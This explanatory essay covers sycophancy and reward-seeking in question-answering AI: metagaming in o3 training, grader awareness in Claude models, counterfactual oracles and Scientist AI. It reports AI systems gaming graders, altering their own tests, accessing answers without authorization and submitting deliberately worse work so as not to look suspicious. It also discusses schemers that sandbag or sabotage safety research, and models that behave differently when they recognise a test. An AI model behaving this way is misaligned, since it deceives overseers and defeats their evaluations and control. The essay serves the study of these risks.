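Some models mention graders in their written reasoning without being asked to. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied this behavior during the same stage of o3's training. They define metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies "outside of the narrative of the scenario". The term comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's actions using knowledge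 that only the player has.

This stage of training included no alignment tasks, but on tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the share of runs in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. That share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in general increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a task where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed existed.

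After this stage, results varied by task. In one test, which tempts the model to claim that it has solved an impossible programming problem, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent by the time OpenAI released the model. In another, which tempts it to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI's researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for better reasons or learned not to write about its graders.

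Metagaming is very rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT's replies in a sample of real conversations, and in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal OpenAI conversations with Codex, the company's coding assistant. This is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT usually flatters people after explicitly working out what a grader will reward, but it doesn't rule out a similar process that the model never puts into words.

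Critics object to the definition of metagaming because a model can't know where the narrative of a prompt ends. Two people might write the same request for a program, one thinking only about the program and the other expecting the model to consider how someone will test it. Thinking about the tests would then be metagaming in response to the first person but not the second, although the model sees the same text.

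The critics also question how the researchers read some transcripts. In one, the model had to say whether a benchmark question was "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It reasoned at length about who had written the question and what they meant. The critics say any careful reader would do the same, because the wording is ambiguous and the question is about evaluation. One of the post's authors replied that the example was meant to show how hard such reasoning is to classify, and agreed that the concept needs improvement.

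The critics are right that thinking about how someone will judge an answer is often part of understanding a request. A writer who considers what an editor wants isn't necessarily trying to manipulate the editor. Other transcripts are harder to explain as attempts to understand the request. In one, the instructions forbade the model to use code for its calculations. The model considered using it anyway, then decided to obey because someone monitoring the conversation might notice.

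The criticism also doesn't explain why metagaming increased during training, although part of the increase could come from models getting better at working out who writes prompts and why. More metagaming doesn't necessarily mean more reward-seeking because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model can reason about its grader and then ignore it or even act against it. In one of the tasks OpenAI's researchers examined closely, the model wrote more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started.

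### Signs of graders inside the model

A model might also take its grader into account without writing about it. Anthropic looked for this in the internal activity of its Claude models and published the results in its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Højmark and colleagues summarize several of the findings.

During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in around 5 percent of the training episodes that Anthropic sampled, including episodes in which the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. Probes showed that Claude Fable 5 represented easily gamed training environments differently from those that were harder to game. This distinction became stronger during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activity to counteract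 its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

The finding about Opus 4.8 concerns only awareness, which may not affect behavior. Students usually know that someone will grade their exam, and many still write what they believe. The Fable 5 experiment is stronger evidence of reward-seeking because it suggests that the model's representation of the grader affected what it did. But altering a model's internal activity can also disrupt unrelated abilities, which usually lowers its reward. An equally large change in an unrelated direction would show how much of the drop in reward came from disruption alone.

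The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that cared only about its score on this task would presumably have submitted the perfect solution. This model was concerned with how its work would look to an overseer. That could still count as reward-seeking, because Højmark and colleagues define graders broadly enough to include monitors.

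### Does any of this meet Turner's criterion?

Turner's criterion requires a system to choose reward over the task more than 70 percent of the time and to try to influence the reward signal itself. The late o3 checkpoint's 87 percent measures a different choice, so it can't be compared with that threshold. In the promise experiment, the grader rewarded finishing the task, so the model didn't have to choose between the task and the reward. It gave up honesty, but it didn't interfere with the grading.

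Some of Højmark and colleagues' tests with ordinary prompts come closer to the choice Turner describes. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. Across tests of this general kind, the early and late o3 checkpoints acted to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 percent of runs, a substantial share but well below 70 percent. The two checkpoints were also much more alike here than in the experiments with implanted beliefs. One possible reason is that when a prompt describes a grader, a model may recognize the test and adjust its answer.

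Redwood's models came closest to influencing the reward signal, since they learned to interfere with the tests that determined their reward. This counts as tampering only if the tests are part of the reward mechanism rather than the task, a question also disputed for the model that overwrote its timer. Either way, Redwood's training had directly rewarded this behavior on coding tasks. When Højmark's team checked the models again after fine-tuning them on the documents, the Kimi model altered its tests in 13 percent of runs and the gpt-oss model in 2 percent.

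In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained models on sycophancy and other kinds of gaming, then tested whether the models would tamper with their own reward. They did so very rarely. Training on milder misbehavior can therefore lead to tampering, but tampering this rare falls far short of the reliable preference that Turner's criterion requires. The models were also much less capable than those of 2026, so their low rate doesn't reliably predict what current models would do.

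None of these results meets Turner's criterion, so they do not refute his prediction. But whether the late o3 checkpoint did what it said it would do depended largely on what it believed its grader would reward.

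## What does each answer imply for the safety of question-answering systems?

If a question-answering system agrees out of habit, developers can usually find the habit with tests and train it away. If it pursues approval or reward, it may find new ways to get them, and a reward-seeker may behave well in safety tests because it recognizes them as tests. But a system without goals can still mislead people, and a company that keeps retraining it on users' reactions may steer those users without anyone planning it.

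Researchers call an AI system that only answers questions an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined oracles as a way to limit what a very intelligent system with flawed goals could do. The known weakness of this approach is that people act on the answers. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong warns that an oracle could manipulate people or make them dependent on it, though he still considers oracles strictly safer than AI systems that aren't restricted to answering questions.

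### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Suppose a city's transport official wants to make buses free and asks an oracle whether this will cut car traffic by a tenth within a year. If the oracle predicts success, she will pay for extra buses and the policy will work. If it predicts failure, she will cut the budget and the policy will fail. Either prediction would come true, so an oracle scored on accuracy would get full marks for either. Warnings have the opposite problem. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

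Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a counterfactual oracle that has no incentive to influence its readers. It works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as next year's traffic.
2. The oracle gives an answer o.
3. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
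4. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone for good. It waits for the outcome, measures F and gives the oracle a reward of −(F − o)².

The oracle can earn reward only in the hidden cases, called erasures, so its best answer is the average value of F it would expect if nobody read the answer. Flattering the official earns nothing, because she never sees an answer that can earn reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

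Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 without a prediction earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a prediction of 6. An oracle scored on answers that people read would do best to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased unread, but the predictions people read stayed wrong because reading them changed the profits.

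The design also limits what people can ask. If the official would drop her plan without a supporting answer, an erasure would leave nothing to measure, so the city would have to commit to trying free buses whenever an answer was erased. She also could not put the question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and predict what would happen once she had read the second one's answer.

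Armstrong and O'Rourke make the worst-case assumption that the oracle is a superintelligent agent that maximizes reward. If the model is not a reward-seeker, their argument about its incentives doesn't apply, but their scoring method can still help. Their network learned only from erasures, and there an agreeable but inaccurate answer scores badly whether it came from a habit or a plan, so training would weaken either one, at least on questions whose answers someone can eventually measure.

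They also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe, such as "yes" and "no". This might stop an oracle from persuading people to release it. It would do little about sycophancy, because the official wants to hear "yes" and the oracle could still say it.

### The official's question under four accounts

Suppose the official instead tells an ordinary chatbot, "I believe free buses will cut traffic by a tenth." Based on the evidence apart from her opinion, the policy has a 30 percent chance of success, but the chatbot tells her it will probably work. The consequences and the best remedy depend on why the chatbot said this.

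| Account | What goes wrong | Can testers predict the error? | Where else does it appear? | What if nobody is grading? | Most suitable remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement heuristic | "I believe" triggers agreement | Yes, once they find the cue | Wherever the cue appears | No change | Preference data that rewards justified disagreement |
| In-context updating | Her opinion counts for too much | Yes, if they vary the source | With any source the model overrates | No change | Training in how to weigh evidence |
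| User-approval seeker | The model says what it expects her to like | Only if they know what it believes about her | In new ways of pleasing users | It still flatters her if she will read the answer | Hiding her view |
| Reward-seeker | The model says what it expects its grader to reward | Only if they know what it believes about its grader | In new ways of scoring well | Unclear, and it may assume a hidden grader | Changing what the grader rewards |

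An agreement heuristic is the easiest to find. The official's staff could ask the same question without her opinion and see whether the answer changed. Developers could then collect more comparisons in which a user confidently states something false and well-informed raters prefer a correction. But the cue that triggers agreement may be hard to guess. Williams and colleagues' model behaved badly only with users who seemed susceptible, so tests with ordinary users could miss a similar habit.

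With in-context updating, the chatbot should consider the official's opinion but gives it too much weight. If she has backed 80 percent of the policies that worked and 60 percent of those that failed, her support should multiply the odds of success by 0.8/0.6, which raises the probability from 30 to about 36 percent. If the chatbot instead used 20 percent for the failed policies, it would multiply the odds by 4 and arrive at 63 percent.

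Hiding her view from the chatbot would prevent this error but lose the little information her support provides. Hiding it also wouldn't help if she attached a consultant's report that the chatbot relied on too heavily. Training the chatbot to resist users is also a poor remedy, since models that defer less to users also tend to learn less from reliable sources. The chatbot needs training with sources of known accuracy, including officials who are usually right.

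A model that seeks its user's approval may make only true statements and still mislead an official who favors free buses. It could describe two cities where free buses reduced traffic and leave out five where they didn't. Better preference data might not fix this, because the model could learn that raters like corrections and still predict that this official will dislike them. Hiding her view removes the information the model needs to flatter her, but it may infer that anyone who asks about free buses favors them. Her staff could instead ask it to compare several policies without indicating which one she prefers.

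A reward-seeker would flatter the official if it expected her to grade its answer, but would try to predict a later traffic count if it expected the count to determine its reward. Developers could therefore improve its answers by changing what they reward, provided that the model believed them and its answer couldn't affect the count. This wouldn't work for questions that nobody can check, such as whether free buses would make the city happier in fifty years. On those, the reward-seeker would do best to say whatever sounded right to its grader.

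Developers who don't know which account is correct could start by hiding users' views from the model. This takes little effort and should reduce errors under every account except the one in which the model seeks reward from a grader other than the user. But the underlying tendency would remain, so the errors could return as soon as a user's opinion reached the model some other way.

### Selection across retrained versions

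A policy without goals can still be unsafe. If a chatbot endorses an official's wasteful plan for free buses, she will waste the same money whether it agreed out of habit or to please her. Honest answers can be dangerous too. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a goalless AI how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it.

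Repeated retraining creates a further risk, because a small user preference for agreement can add up to a large change even if no single round makes one. In the earlier example of RLHF, a reward gap of 0.5 raised agreement from 20 to 65 percent. Suppose the gap is only 0.1, so users choose the agreeing answer 52.5 percent of the time. One round of ideal training with the same penalty then raises agreement from 20 to 27 percent. But if the company trains each new version from the last one and penalizes only departures from that version, agreement reaches 65 percent after five rounds and 93 percent after ten.

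In this calculation, the users' tastes stay the same and the model moves toward them. Selection can also favor versions that change the users. Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot for a month. Their answers are equally popular at first, but version A often tells users that a plan's critics tend to misunderstand it, while version B suggests asking the budget office. By the end of the month, A's users have stopped consulting anyone else and like its reassurance more than they used to. A now gets better ratings, so the company builds the next version from it.

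This can happen without either version representing next month's ratings. A's remark about critics could be a mere habit, just as an orchid's scent attracts wasps without any planning by the orchid. Yet after several such trials, the chatbot might be very good at making users rely on it. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the agent would be the company, tests and training together.

An answer gets credit for making the user easier to please next month if the company chooses between whole versions of the model after a month, but not if it scores each answer separately and immediately. The example is hypothetical, and real users might get tired of reassurance or notice that their plans keep failing. But OpenAI used both thumbs-up clicks and A/B tests with the GPT-4o update, so the methods in the example already exist.

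A model with frozen weights can't drift in this way. Its answers to a given prompt keep the same probabilities, so researchers can measure its biases once and the official's staff can learn to allow for them. But freezing doesn't remove goals that the model already has. A frozen user-approval seeker could still infer what the official likes from her messages and adapt its next answer. A frozen model also goes out of date, and selection starts again if the company chooses its replacement according to users' reactions.

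If a model is frozen, a heuristic of agreeing with users may be less worrying than a goal of winning their approval. But if the model is retrained many times, the resulting series of heuristics could influence users in much the same way as a model that sought their approval.

### What safety tests can reveal

Suppose the city tests a chatbot on 200 questions with known answers before letting officials use it. If the chatbot has a habit of agreeing with whatever follows "I believe," it will fail whenever a test question contains a mistaken belief, and its developers can work on the problem. A reward-seeking chatbot may recognize the test and answer everything correctly, then flatter officials once it expects their ratings to count, so its good score is weak evidence of how it will behave later. This concern is plausible because the o3 checkpoint broke or kept promises depending on what it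 believed its grader wanted.

A heuristic that fails in a limited way can still do a lot of harm if a chatbot repeats it in millions of conversations. A model may also have hundreds of heuristics, each with its own cue. That would make its behavior harder to predict than the behavior of a model known to seek reward, much of which follows from that one goal.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses this last point to argue that some reward-seekers are less dangerous than models with long-term aims. He compares models that want reward only within the current episode (the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit) with "schemers," which earn reward to gain power later. A schemer is an extreme case of the instrumental reward-seeker described earlier.

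In what Carlsmith calls an honest test, developers give the model credible evidence that its grader will reward dishonesty on this occasion, and see what it does. A model whose goal is reward within the episode has no reason to hide that goal, so it lies and reveals it. A schemer may stay honest and give up the reward, because developers who trust it may give it more power later.

Reward-seekers and schemers also differ in how hard they try. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to hack a computer so that a blue banana appears on its screen. Anyone can check whether the banana is there, so a reward-seeker will do its best, and its developers will learn what it can do. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide its ability. It might also sabotage safety research, while a reward-seeker would mostly try to make its research look good. Weak supervision could miss both problems, but sabotage that serves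 a plan to take power is much worse than work that merely impresses the supervisor.

Carlsmith's framework suggests that a model seeking user approval would be easier still to expose. He describes models that ignore reward and pursue some other aim within the episode, such as following their curiosity, even in a test where they know this will lower their reward. A chatbot that wanted only to please its user would likewise flatter her in a test that penalized flattery.

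These advantages depend on short episodes. If developers score the free-bus prediction by counting cars a year later, a reward-seeker has a reason to care about the count all year. Carlsmith warns that editing rewards retroactively can extend a model's horizon in the same way. Basing rewards on real outcomes, the natural remedy for flattery, may therefore give a reward-seeker longer-term aims, unless something like erasure keeps its answers from affecting those outcomes. Carlsmith also thinks the risk of getting caught may lead schemers to behave much like other reward-seekers for a long time.

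### Training for prediction instead of approval

Another approach is to avoid training on approval. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would learn to explain its data rather than to please or imitate people. One part would generate theories about the world and weigh them by how well they fit the evidence. The other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

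The design treats opinions differently from facts. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Yoshua Bengio founded, explains that the training data would record most text as a fact about who said what. The official's message would become "the official said she believes free buses will cut traffic," which is true whatever happens to the traffic. The system would then separately estimate the chance of success, using her statement as evidence. In principle, this avoids both flattery and excessive trust, and the official would get the 36 percent estimate calculated earlier.

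LawZero says that writing "I believe" wouldn't make such a system sycophantic. This is a claim about the design, not a test result. Removing the reward for approval doesn't ensure that the system judges sources correctly. If it overestimated how often officials were right, it would still be too optimistic about free buses.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, add the rule that the effects of the system's published answers must never influence its training or the choice of its successors. This would rule out training on thumbs-up clicks, as well as month-long trials like the one between versions A and B.

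The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Roughly, to cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible predictors would do this, and nothing in the training favors them. The proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes, such as a tendency to believe officials too readily. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but doesn't give a finished method for it.

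Even an honest predictor could influence events. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that if several predictions would each come true once published, the system could in effect choose among them. They suggest asking the system to predict what would happen if someone deleted its answer immediately, an approach similar to the counterfactual oracle. A second copy of the system could then estimate whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

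In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic says the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player when someone makes the moves it rates highest. Similarly, if the official always adopted the policy the oracle rated most likely to succeed, the oracle would be setting policy. A defender of the proposal replies that agents are dangerous because their outputs are selected to bring about an outcome, even when people try to prevent it. An oracle's answers depend only on what is true, so they don't change to get around the official's resistance.

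This reply is convincing for an oracle that answers according to the truth, but it doesn't show that training will produce one. Another participant notes that if a system without goals needs much more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra training might bring back some of the risk.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't learn what causes what by observation alone, and that one that never experiments will fall behind its competitors. A commenter answers that causes usually come before their effects and that people mostly describe causes correctly, so text already contains a good deal of causal information. Bengio's plan also lets people run experiments the system suggests. In his introduction to an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin reports critics' concern that the method may arrive too late even if it works. *AI Safety* (2026) supports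 the design but recommends independent checks and operational controls around it.

Bengio told Wiblin that people want agents, and that he is now working on building them from honest predictors. Such an agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, then choose accordingly. A company could build a flatterer the same way, by having its program use the predictor to find the answer the official would like best. The chatbot would have approval as a goal, but that goal would be in the company's own code, where an auditor could read it.
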